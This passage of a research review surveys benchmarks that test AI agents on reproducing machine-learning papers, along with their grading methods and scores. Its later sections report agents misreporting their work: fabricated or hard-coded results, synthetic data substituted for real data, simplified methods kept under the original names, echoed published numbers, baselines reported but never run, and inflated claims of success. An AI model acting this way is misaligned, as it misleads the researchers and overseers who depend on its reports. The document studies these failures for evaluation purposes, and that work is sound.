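An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand, so Starace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini language model, which grades an attempt for about $66. The model grades one criterion at a time. For a code criterion, it reads the source files, or the ten it ranks as most relevant if they are too long to read together. For a result criterion, it reads the output files and the log but not the source code. An attempt that gets a correct number by the wrong method could therefore earn the marks for results, and the model would detect the wrong method only when grading the code criteria.

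To check the judge, the team graded attempts at five papers by hand. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were right with the share of true passes that it found. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49 here. The judge scored 0.83 overall, but its performance varied with the kind of criterion:

| | Code development | Execution | Result match |
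|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria in the 20 rubrics | 3,674 | 4,076 | 566 |
| Judge's F1 score | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 papers | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1 with 36 hours, 20 papers | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best human attempts, 3 papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

In the main test, each of the six models had up to 12 hours per paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four scored below 10%. Nearly all of Claude's marks came from code criteria, which the judge grades least reliably. The agents' submitted scripts ran for an average of only 5.5 minutes, so few can have repeated the papers' heavier experiments.

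Every model except Claude often stopped early, reporting that it had finished or had met a problem it could not solve. Starace and colleagues therefore tried a version of the agent that worked in small steps and could not end its own run. This raised o1's score to 24.4%, and to 26.0% when it was given 36 hours, but lowered Claude's to 16.1%, which shows that a change in instructions could reverse the ranking of the two models.

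The team also recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. Three of them attempted each of four papers and could use AI assistants. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with 48 hours of work, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. The agent was ahead at first but gained little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. The comparison probably favours the people, because it takes the best of three human attempts but appears to use the average of o1's runs.

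Even these people earned only 8.9% of the marks for results. A perfect score would require reproducing everything in the rubric within the limits of the set-up, which probably no one could do in a week or two. Starace and colleagues did not expect the authors' own repositories to get full marks either, because they found that the code was often incomplete or faulty.

### Newer scores

Many researchers cannot afford the full benchmark, so Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which does not require running the code. On this version, o1 scored 43.4% in 2025, and Hu and colleagues' ReproAgent scored 73.7% in August 2026. ReproAgent's score is slightly above the 72.4% that the best human attempts earned on code criteria, although the people worked on only three of the papers and also had to run their experiments. ReproAgent achieved its score with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which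 is no longer among the strongest models, so agents can probably score higher.

A high Code-Dev score is weak evidence that an agent would reproduce a paper's results. Across o1's attempts, the correlation between Code-Dev and full scores was only 0.48. The line that Starace and colleagues fitted to those attempts predicts that a Code-Dev score of 73.7% would correspond to about 38% on the full benchmark. This estimate is little more than a guess for a different agent and model, but it shows how much of the benchmark the cheaper Code-Dev version leaves out.

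*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends this type of test to other sciences and grades more strictly. The evaluator deletes every output the agent generated, restores only the submitted package and reruns it without internet access. A rubric requirement earns credit only if evidence from this rerun supports it, so code that merely looks right would earn far less than it does on Code-Dev. Ordinary programs check properties such as units, file formats and numerical tolerances, so a language model does not have to judge everything.

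### Rubrics written by language models

The work of writing rubrics by hand is the main obstacle to a larger PaperBench. Starace and colleagues found in 2025 that models could summarise papers well but could not write a reliable rubric from start to finish. *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two models and four ways of generating rubrics for paper reproduction. It compared the machine-written rubrics with expert ones, both in wording and in the scores they produced for the same attempts. The best method came close to the human baseline on scores, while the gains in wording were smaller.

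Hong and colleagues also found that the machine-written rubrics were often too fine-grained, tended to give high scores and were less tailored to a paper's field. The first two faults may be connected. If a model adds nine easy code criteria to the four in the leaf rubric and the agent meets all nine, the score for the code branch rises from 0.75 to 0.92 for the same program.

Machine-written rubrics also differ from one another in the scores they produce. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compares three rubrics that a model generated independently for each programming task. Although the rubrics had about ten criteria each and nearly the same distribution of weight, the same submission's score varied about four times as much between rubrics (a standard deviation of 0.081) as between repeated judgments under the same rubric (0.020). Averaging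 repeated judgments under one rubric would do little to reduce this larger source of error. An evaluator would need to average over several rubrics or have an expert choose one.

It is uncertain whether a machine-written rubric is better than none. Falck and colleagues compared their judge, which used a separate rubric for each task, with a judge that used the same model but followed one set of general instructions for every task. The judge with rubrics agreed better with human rankings and was more consistent. However, the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which simple machine-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a test for judges from 55.6% to 42.9%. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because the tasks differ and GPT-4o is a much older model than the GPT-5.5 behind Falck and colleagues' judge.

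The purpose of the rubric also matters. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had a model edit answers to 105 health questions. When the edits made an answer fail every criterion of a machine-written rubric, it also failed 55 to 70% of the expert criteria it had previously met. When the edits made an answer pass every machine-written criterion, it improved much less on the expert criteria. With rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the edited answers met 11% of the expert criteria they had previously failed, and rubrics from two other models brought no reliable gain.

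The study did not test paper reproduction, but if the same pattern holds there, machine-written rubrics will be more useful for catching a broken attempt than for improving a decent one. That would be a problem for training methods like Faraday's, in which the agent learns to raise its score on such rubrics.

### When the paper and its code disagree

Even an expert's rubric assumes that the paper describes one method and that this method produced the published results. *SciCoQA* collects cases in which a paper and its code conflict. Its 92 real cases, from 72 papers, come from complaints on the code-sharing site GitHub and from published attempts to reproduce papers. Another 543 are artificial, made by having a model alter existing code. Its definition of a conflict excludes ordinary bugs and default settings that a user can change to match the paper.

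In one example, the paper describes a network layer that multiplies its input by one learned number and adds another, but the code first squeezes both numbers into the range between 0 and 1. The layer in the code can therefore never amplify its input or shift it downwards, while the paper's layer can do both. About a quarter of the real cases concern the algorithm and another quarter the loss, so many conflicts affect central parts of a method.

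The collection can't be used to estimate how common such conflicts are, because it starts from cases that someone had already noticed. Some of the repositories are also reimplementations by people other than the authors. Still, public complaints probably miss many conflicts. The researchers checked the conflicts that three models had reported for 20 papers and added the confirmed ones to those already known. This brought the total to 129, or more than six per paper.

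Language models can help find these conflicts but cannot yet confirm that there are none. The best of the 22 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real cases, though newer models may do better. On the 20 papers, 88% of the conflicts GPT-5 reported were genuine, but it found only about half of the 129. The hardest cases to detect were those where the code contains an important step that the paper never mentions. A model has no sentence to compare such a step with, and has to distinguish a part of the method from routine programming.

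Whether the code or the paper's text defines the method depends on the question. The code produced the published number, so anyone asking how the authors obtained it has to treat the code as the method. A reimplementation tests the published description, so it has to be judged against the text. PaperBench supplements the text with the authors' clarifications, which can settle what they meant to do, but the authors may not remember exactly what their code did.

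A rubric that requires both the described method and the published number may therefore be impossible to satisfy. In the network layer example, a program that follows the paper might never reach the score that the authors obtained with the restricted numbers. When both versions are available, a grader can run them both. If the results agree, the conflict does not affect the claim. If only the version in the code reaches the published number, the agent that followed the text should keep its marks for faithfulness, and the authors should correct the paper.

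## How often agents succeed, and where they stop

RECLAIM tests how often agents reproduce a paper's result, because partial credit on a rubric is of little use to a researcher who needs that result. Salunkhe and colleagues built it from 100 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers whose authors had released everything it needed. On papers without released code, the best rate was 15%. The top results in other recent tests range from under 10% to 100%, largely because the tasks differ.

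### One result from each paper

Before any agent started, the team chose the experiment in each paper that needs the least computing time but still supports the central claim. For SharpZO, a method for adapting a vision-language model to new tasks, the target is an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The agent receives the paper, its supplement, links to any released materials and the target number, but must work out which settings produce that number. It also installs the software, fixes errors and decides how to use a fixed allowance of computing time, measured in hours on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

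The papers fall into three tiers according to what their authors released:

- *Run* (34 papers): code, data and trained weights are all available, so the agent only has to run them.
- *Retrain* (33 papers): the weights are missing, so the agent must train the model first.
- *Reimplement* (33 papers): the code is missing, so the agent must write it from the paper, using public data.

Having the same number of papers in each tier makes comparisons between tiers more precise, but it doesn't reflect the mix of papers at the conference. A language model fully classified 687 papers, placing 33% in Run, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. The rest had no experiments or lacked something essential. The team also excluded papers that needed a paid model or more than 96 H100-hours.

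For 62 of the papers, the agent had to come within the authors' stated tolerance or, if they gave none, within 5% of the published value. For most of the others, it had to beat a stated baseline or clear a threshold. A relative tolerance allows a different margin depending on how the result is reported. In the leaf example, 5% of a 92% accuracy is 4.6 points, so a program that scored 87.4% would pass, even though the standard method scores 88%. If the paper had reported the same result as an 8% error rate, the margin would be only 0.4 points.

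Claude Sonnet 5 graded each run from 0 to 10 using the logs and output files, and a score of 8 or more counted as a reproduction. Human graders scored the same runs without seeing the model's grades. The model's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.82 when measured against the human graders' verdicts, about the same as PaperBench's judge.

Salunkhe and colleagues tested three open-weight models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, but no Claude, GPT or Gemini model, because of the cost. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest models available in 2026 would do. Each agent attempted each paper only once, so small differences between agents may be due to chance.

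| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | Cost per run | Cost per confirmed reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | $13.66 | $50 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | $18.56 | $80 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | $10.45 | $80 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | $6.17 | $61 |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% | $12.21 | $66 |

The best rates fall steadily as authors release less, from 41% to 27% to 15%, but DeepSeek is the only agent whose own results follow that pattern. For the four agents together, missing weights made almost no difference, while missing code cut the rate by more than half. Even for DeepSeek, the difference between Run and Reimplement is statistically significant, but the difference between Run and Retrain is not. If DeepSeek's rates held for the mix of papers at the conference, it would reproduce about 30% of the papers an agent could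 attempt.

The costs cover the agents' tokens and computing time (78% of the total). They exclude grading, which someone would have to pay for in practice, because a user who buys five or six runs for $66 still has to find out which one succeeded.

### Where the runs stopped

Most failed runs ended with computing time left. On average they had used 29% of their allowance, and the four agents together used 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours available. Some of that time was bound to go unused, since even an experiment that needed only a few minutes was allotted eight hours. But the team's estimates imply that running every experiment once per agent would take about 4,600 H100-hours, and the agents used only 41% of that.

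The gap was widest for the twelve papers with the most expensive experiments, where the agents used about 11% of the estimated requirement and one of 48 runs succeeded. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that expensive experiments are also more complicated. Eight of the twelve papers also had no released code, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of missing code.

To see what went wrong, they had a language model read each run's record and assign one of nine labels:

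| Label | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ran, outside tolerance | The agent ran the right experiment but missed the target | 76 |
| Reproduced | The agent reached the target with its own run | 72 |
| Reimplemented but did not check the result | The agent wrote its own version of the method, or part of it, without checking any stage against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Wrong experiment | The agent ran an experiment other than the one behind the target | 46 |
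| Wrong artifact measured | The agent used different weights or data from those the target required | 38 |
| Failed before any number was produced | The program worked, but the run ended too soon | 31 |
| Build and dependency failures | Most of the run went on installing software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | The agent read, searched and downloaded, then stopped | 13 |
| Echoed a shipped number | The agent's own result missed, so it reported one from the authors' files | 9 |

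Another 28 attempts have no label. The grader confirmed 73 reproductions, one more than the table shows, because one of them is labeled as a wrong artifact.

The 76 runs that missed the target are the hardest to interpret. No person repeated the experiments on the same computers, so a miss could reflect an error by the agent, a different random seed, different hardware or an error in the paper. If all 76 agents had done everything right, the overall success rate would be 37% instead of 18%. That is an extreme assumption, because the grader put 60 runs in the band meant mainly for results that clearly miss.

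Building on an unchecked reimplementation is a more obvious mistake. In one run, MiniMax-M2.7 rebuilt a paper's baseline and got 54.2%, where the paper reports 61.4%. It went on to implement the new method without resolving the difference, and reached only 40.8% against a target of 65.9%. If it had investigated the seven-point gap first, it would at least have had less code to search for the fault.

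DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this kind of checking well on a paper about LayerNorm Scaling, a change to how language models are trained. The paper's script converted the chosen method's name to lower case and then compared it with "LNS" in capitals, so the new method never switched on. The agent found the bug by comparing the repository with an older copy of the code in the paper's supplement. Before starting any training, it corrected the comparison and confirmed that the model's output now differed from the standard method's. The final result met the target.

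The two agents with the highest average grades, DeepSeek and Muse Spark, had fewer unchecked reimplementations than the other two (20 against 43), but they measured the wrong artifact slightly more often (21 runs against 17). They also had 53 of the 76 runs that used the right experiment but missed the result, which suggests that getting the details right becomes the main obstacle once an agent can find and run the experiment.

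Agents often misjudged their own results. They claimed 128 reproductions and the grader confirmed 73, so at least 55 of the claims lacked sufficient evidence. MiniMax claimed 43 reproductions when only 10 of its runs qualified, but DeepSeek claimed 19 when 27 qualified, so the gap between the totals understates the number of errors.

### Starting from working code

Agents do far better when they only have to rerun code that is known to work. CORE-Bench tests this with research projects that someone has already rerun successfully. In its hardest version, the agent gets the code, the data and a readme file, but no list of commands. It must install the software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output, such as which group of patients had the highest median on a heart measurement.

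On the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*, the organisers declared the benchmark solved after the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code. A related page, *Claude Code*, lists an automatic score of 77.8% for this combination, so the verdict depended partly on correcting the grading by hand.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) then examined the benchmark's 45 tasks more closely. It found 15 errors, including wrong reference answers and impossible tasks, and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer the agent could read from an existing file. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all 39 tasks in a corrected set correctly, and several other agents missed only one. Two agents also completed all 19 tasks in a further set drawn mainly from engineering and physics.

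The scores depended heavily on the scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the corrected tasks in OpenAI's Codex but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%. A low score may therefore reflect the scaffold as well as the model. RECLAIM used one plain scaffold for every agent, which makes the comparison fair but may understate what each agent could do in a scaffold designed for it.

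Nadgir and colleagues also found that agents did better when they repaired the original code than when they replaced it. Targeted fixes succeeded 95% of the time and rewrites 68%. The gap was almost the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because agents rewrite code on harder tasks. In one targeted fix, some agents traced a program's crash to a 108-byte limit on the length of its folder's path and changed a single setting to avoid it.

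RECLAIM's records show a similar but less clear pattern. Agents ran the original paper's main script in 58 of the 73 successful runs and 160 of the 299 failed ones. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of running the script, because many of the failures involved papers without released code, which had no script to run.

The agents on CORE-Bench judged their own work as poorly as those on RECLAIM, but they were underconfident. Five Codex agents passed 93% of their repeated runs while reporting an average confidence of 32%. None was better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. A user could not have relied on either group to flag the runs that needed checking.

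Nadgir and colleagues also measured how much time an agent saves. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce single results from 20 papers, using the authors' materials. They worked alone in 25 sessions and with GPT-5.4 in Codex in another 25. Working alone took about 2.1 times as long, and five of the solo sessions hit the three-hour limit, while no agent sessions did. The agent needed no human help in 19 of its sessions. The study did not establish whether the reproduced results were correct.

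Agents' results worsen quickly once part of the working code is missing. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) tested this with AutoExperiment, described in *From Reproduction to Replication*. They took the code for four papers that other researchers had already reproduced and removed some of the functions (short blocks of code with a specific job). An agent received the damaged code, the paper without its numerical results, and the command for running the experiment. It had to fill in the gaps and get every result within 5% of the original code's.

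With one function missing, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 36.5% of tasks. With two missing, it succeeded on 9.6%, and with five missing, most models almost never succeeded. Kim and colleagues presented the work at a 2026 conference, but the models in their main comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, and each attempt was limited to 30 minutes and $1 of model usage. Current agents would probably score much higher.

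The pattern should hold for later models too, because errors compound. If an agent has a 36.5% chance of writing each function correctly, and the chances are independent, it will get two right 13% of the time, which is close to the measured 9.6%. By the same arithmetic, an agent that gets each function right 95% of the time would complete only 36% of projects that need 20 functions, unless it can find and fix its errors.

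Access to the paper also mattered more when more code was missing. When one function was missing, GPT-4o scored 35.3% with the paper and 34.1% without it, because it could often infer the missing code from the rest. When four were missing, it never succeeded without the paper. A test that removes only a little code may therefore measure general programming skill more than the ability to implement a paper.

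### Higher bars for success

A reproduction can also fail after the program runs. *PAPERBENCHX* contains 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. An agent must reconstruct a key experiment in the field's specialised software, and the result counts as a full reproduction only if it earns more than 90% of the marks. Experts had already completed every task within its limits, so agents do not fail because a paper is impossible to reproduce.

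GPT-6 Astra did best, fully reproducing 13 papers (14%). Claude Fable 5.1 reproduced 12 and Claude Fable 5 reproduced 11, with help from Claude Opus 5 on tasks they refused. There were 71 tasks that none of the ten agents completed. The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the ten agents and comes from the same company as Astra, so a lead of one or two papers is weak evidence that Astra is better.

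The same agents scored much higher on partial credit, with GPT-6 Astra averaging 59%. Agents averaged about 62% of the marks for building the scientific model and for running it, but only 43% for validation, which means analysing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim. Only 53 of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both building and running the model qualified as full reproductions. On one task, GPT-6 Astra earned all the marks for running a simulation of a component that couples light into a chip, but only 42% for validation.

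In these fields, a simulation can finish and still represent the wrong object, for example because the agent misplaced the point where a signal enters an antenna. Results also varied by field, from an average partial score of 84% in materials science to 34% for radio-frequency filters, so an overall rate is a poor estimate for any one field.

For 47 of the 48 tasks in *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took the code released with a computer-science paper, deleted the part that implements the paper's contribution and asked agents to write a better replacement. The remaining task is an original code-breaking challenge. Agents have five hours and no internet access. They can submit versions of their code as they work and receive a score for each, but the final grade also depends on test cases they have never seen.

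Twelve agents attempted each of the 48 tasks once. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 (58%), and each of the others passed fewer than half. All twelve failed the same 16 tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in a news article, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, that by December two Gemini 4 models had 26 passes each on a larger leaderboard, and that the top models cost roughly $17 to $40 per task.

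To pass, an agent must meet every requirement on every test case, but it doesn't always have to beat the original code on each one. For SVG-EAR, a method that speeds up video generation by estimating part of the calculation, the agent's code must run at least 4% faster than the original and keep image quality within narrow margins of it. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster on every clip and had better average quality, but it failed because two clips fell short on quality.

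An implementation can also pass despite weaknesses that the grading didn't cover. In one task, agents designed a circuit that decides which data packet a network device sends next. Claude Opus 5.5 produced the fastest design, but it was among the largest and could not handle queues as big as those the original was built for. It passed because the requirements covered speed and correctness, not size. The original may have been deliberately designed to run slower in exchange for more capacity.

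### Why the figures differ

These tests measure different kinds of success, so their percentages do not form a single scale:

| Test | What the agent gets | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, corrected version | Working code, data and a readme | Correct answers about the output | 100% of 39 tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| RECLAIM, Run | Paper, code, data and weights | One chosen result, often within 5% | 41% of 34 papers (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
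| RECLAIM, Retrain | Paper, code and data | One chosen result, often within 5% | 27% of 33 papers (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2) |
| RECLAIM, Reimplement | Paper and public data | One chosen result, often within 5% | 15% of 33 papers (Muse Spark 1.2) |
| AutoExperiment, one function missing | Paper, the remaining code and the command | Every result within 5% of the original code's | 36.5% of 85 tasks (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
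| AutoExperiment, two functions missing | Paper, the remaining code and the command | Every result within 5% of the original code's | 9.6% of 94 tasks (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| PAPERBENCHX | Paper, task description and scientific software | More than 90% of the marks after a clean rerun | 14% of 93 papers (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierCS 2 | Repository without the paper's contribution | Every requirement met on every test case | 58% of 48 tasks (Claude Opus 5.5) |

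Comparisons within a single test give the clearest evidence of how missing code affects agents, because the models and grading stay the same. In both RECLAIM and AutoExperiment, agents do much worse when code is missing. But missing code cannot explain why agents got 100% on CORE-Bench and at most 41% in RECLAIM's Run tier, since both supply all the code.

Part of the explanation is how the researchers chose the papers. CORE-Bench includes only code that someone has already rerun. Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the files for their papers were available, but not that they gave the published result. RECLAIM's agents also had to identify the right settings and work on an unusual type of computer. MiniMax got stuck installing software for eight Run papers, and five of those involved packages with no ready-made version for that computer's processors. These conditions are probably closer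 to what a researcher faces with a newly published paper, where nobody has yet confirmed that the code works.

Success rates also depend on how much of a paper an agent must reproduce. RECLAIM requires only one chosen number, while a task in PAPERBENCHX has a median of 38 criteria, and an agent must earn at least 90% of the marks to succeed. PaperBench's best score in 2025, 21.0%, was an average of partial credit, so it is most comparable to the 59% average score in PAPERBENCHX, not the 14% success rate, though the two benchmarks use different papers, models and rubrics.

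Agents beat the authors' code more often than they match a published result. One likely reason is that an agent in FrontierCS 2 starts with a repository where everything outside its task already works, and it may use any method. One agent passed a task about private database lookups by replacing some of the values in the server's replies with two checksums, an idea borrowed from disk storage. This is useful engineering, but it does not test whether the paper's method works as described. *NatureBench* (2026) takes a similar approach in the natural sciences, and its agents try to match or surpass the best result in the source paper.

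An agent that must match a paper's reported result has less freedom than one that only has to build a good system. It has to follow the paper's method, and it may also have to recover an arbitrary choice, such as an unusual way of splitting the data, that a good system wouldn't need.

Time limits affect some tests far more than others. NatureBench allows four hours for every task, and Salunkhe and colleagues cite its finding that 24.4% of failed runs lacked enough time or budget. AutoExperiment allows half an hour, which leaves little room for debugging, and 69% of first attempts crashed. In RECLAIM, most agents stopped long before their computing time ran out, so a longer limit alone would probably change little.

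Several of these figures also come from a single attempt per task, so they understate what a user could get from repeated attempts. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o five tries with one function missing, the share of tasks it solved at least once rose from 35% to 48%. But a user must be able to recognise the correct attempt to benefit, and a model that chose among its own attempts achieved only part of this improvement.

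The model's effect is the hardest to separate from the other factors. RECLAIM's strongest agent was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A newer relative of that model took part in PAPERBENCHX, where it fully reproduced 7 papers and GPT-6 Astra reproduced 13. This suggests that RECLAIM's rates would rise with a stronger model, but the numbers are too small to predict by how much. Salunkhe and colleagues have released their papers, targets and grading rules, and leave testing a stronger model to groups that can afford it.

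## Runs that look like reproductions and are not

A *false success* is a run that an agent or a person reports as a reproduction although the run's evidence does not support that claim. In RECLAIM, at least 55 of the agents' claimed reproductions were false successes. A crash wastes some of the user's time, but a false success can lead people to rely on a result that nobody has checked.

### How false successes arise

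The crudest false success contains a number that no experiment produced. In the leaf example, an agent whose training runs keep failing might write the published 92% into its results table. Sometimes the invented number is in the code instead. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe an AI-written conference submission that reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for a method called BiCA. The submission defined this rate as the share of attempts that reached the goal, but its evaluation script counted no attempts. The script added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, which also produced a believable error bar. Rerunning it would not expose the problem, because each run would print another plausible number.

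Some agents do run an experiment, but it is easier than the paper's. An agent that cannot download the leaf photographs might generate artificial images and report its accuracy on those. Chen and colleagues found the comment "For demonstration, creating synthetic data" in the code behind another submission's claim about real datasets. A smaller experiment can still be good evidence, as in Replica's one-hour tasks, if it tests the same claim and the report states what changed.

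An agent can also simplify the method and keep its name. PaperCoder's version of universal neural functionals kept only one of the many required groupings, and it would be a false success if someone published its results under that name. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account of four attempts at autonomous research, three of which failed, lists "implementation drift under pressure" among the recurring faults. In a typical case, the full method might run out of memory and the agent might remove the difficult part. If that part contributed little to the original result, the simplified program may still reach the published number.

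Code that an agent remembers from training is harder to recognise, because the program may be correct. Language models train on public code, which can include the paper's repository. An agent that recalls the released word2vec program will probably match the published results, but it has not shown that anyone could build word2vec from the paper. Its code would also repeat any departures from the paper in the released program, and these are the best clue that an agent is remembering. A stronger test would change a detail in the paper and check whether the agent's code follows the altered text or the original program. Salunkhe and colleagues consider the risk lower for papers without released code. For papers with released code, they point out that a remembered set-up often would not run on their computers, though an agent could still remember the method.

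The last kind is a comparison in which the agent tunes one method more than the other. Suppose it tries 20 settings for the new leaf-disease method and one for the standard method, that the two methods are equally good, that the settings make no real difference, and that chance alone moves each accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the agent reports its best test score, the new method will appear about 1.5 points better on average, because the best of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. When settings do matter, the false advantage can be much larger. An agent might get 90% with the tuned method and 86% with the untuned one, and so match the paper's four-point gap. Graders who check the difference between two methods therefore need to know how much tuning each received.

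### Machine-written papers checked against their code

The most detailed measurements of these problems come from papers in which agents report their own research. Most of these papers are not reproductions, but readers face the same problem with both kinds of work: checking whether the written result matches the code and output behind it.

Chen and colleagues collected 144 papers written mainly by AI systems, along with their code. Three automated research systems wrote 90 of them, and the other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as their main authors. A coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, listed the numerical results and figures in each paper and compared them with the code and stored logs, running the code when reading alone was not enough. It verified 50.0% of the 6,978 claims, found a mismatch in 21.2% and could not determine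 whether the other 28.8% were correct.

Human experts then examined the 144 mismatches that Claude Code reported in a sample of 30 papers and confirmed 142. This precision of 98.6% does not measure how many mismatches Claude Code missed. A second checker, Codex with GPT-5.4, reported 337 mismatches in the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270. If the two checkers divided the papers into claims in similar ways, Claude Code missed at least 128 genuine mismatches that Codex found. The 21.2% is therefore probably too low for these papers.

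Mismatch rates also varied widely by source. Mismatches affected 0.4% of the claims from FARS, the newest of the three systems, and 53.6% of the claims in rejected conference submissions. The 27 rejected papers account for about half of all mismatches in the study. The rate for accepted submissions was about 12%, but the checker could not verify roughly two thirds of their claims, so missing code may explain part of the difference.

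### Error or fabrication

The word "fabrication" is more useful when reserved for a reported result that no experiment produced. If an experiment ran but was faulty, or the agent misread its output, the result is an error. Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" more broadly, for every mismatch, even one caused by an ordinary bug.

About 40% of the mismatches involved simulated or hard-coded values, or artificial data in place of real data. Another 37% or so involved wrong formulas, steps that differed from the paper's description, or bugs, all of which could be honest mistakes. A language model sorted the cases, so these shares are approximate.

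The code often shows which of the two happened. In BiCA, for example, it used a constant in place of a measurement. When the code does compute a result, the history of the run matters more. One FARS paper reported an improvement of about 10 percentage points, but its stored results file recorded 2.2. The system may have read the wrong line, or it may have replaced a disappointing number. A full transcript could show whether the system saw the 2.2 before it wrote the 10, and whether any earlier run had given 10.

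Copying errors should make results look worse about as often as they make them look better, so if mismatches across many runs nearly always favour success, they need another explanation. That explanation could still be innocent, since an agent that investigates bad results and accepts good ones will remove the bugs that hurt its score and leave the ones that help. These tests apply whether or not an agent can intend to deceive.

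### Reviewing the text alone

Most peer reviewers read the paper and not the code, so false successes go unnoticed. The AI reviewers at Agents4Science raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 mismatches that Chen and colleagues found in the submissions. Of the 49 reviews that caught any, 63% did so through contradictions within the text and 4% by noticing that the code differed from the text.

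People reading the text catch more, but they also have limits. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) summarised eight prize-winning ICML 2025 papers as hypotheses, experimental designs, metrics and key findings, and asked six automated research systems to produce a full paper from each summary. The systems produced 45 manuscripts. Eight were too short to review, and automated reviewers accepted ten of the other 37. Experienced machine-learning researchers, who knew that AI systems had written the papers, then wrote three reviews of each of those ten. In 59% of these reviews, the researchers identified fabricated or unsupported claims.

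The figure is a share of reviews, not of papers or claims, and it describes systems that ran mostly on older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. One of these systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running any experiments, so any experimental result it presented as its own was invented. Reviewers flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of the reviews of its papers, the lowest rate of the four systems that reached this stage. A careful reader can judge whether a claim is plausible, but a well-written invention can seem more plausible than a clumsy report of a real experiment.

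*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews with and without access to the code. In its test system, ResearchArena, three coding agents each made three attempts at each of 13 computer-science topics, producing 117 papers. An automated reviewer first scored the text on the ten-point scale of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. All three agents then reviewed every paper with its code and logs, and two of the researchers inspected each paper by hand.

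| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the text alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Drop in score when reviewers had the code and logs | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Papers that did not match their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

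Claude Code's papers scored about the same as an average human submission to ICLR (5.42) when reviewers saw only the text, but the researchers judged that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference. Scores were lower when reviewers also had the code. Different reviewers produced the two sets of scores, so access to the code may not explain the whole drop, but inspection by hand found problems that were not visible in the text. For instance, Kimi Code sometimes reported scores for baselines it had never run.

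Codex had a low mismatch rate, but it planned an average of only 5.7 experiments per attempt, compared with 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often presented its papers as pilot studies. An agent can report its work accurately and still have too little evidence for its conclusion. All three agents also tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own papers discussed newer ones. Outdated baselines make a new method look better than it is, much as untuned ones do.

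### When 936 agents checked each other

A much larger study gave agents the chance to catch such faults in each other's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the experiment, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the preprint-discussion site alphaXiv. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies, shared their code and data, reviewed one another, and founded a journal.

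At first, the journal's referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The corrected drafts described the limitation, and the referees treated that disclosure as if it were the flaw.

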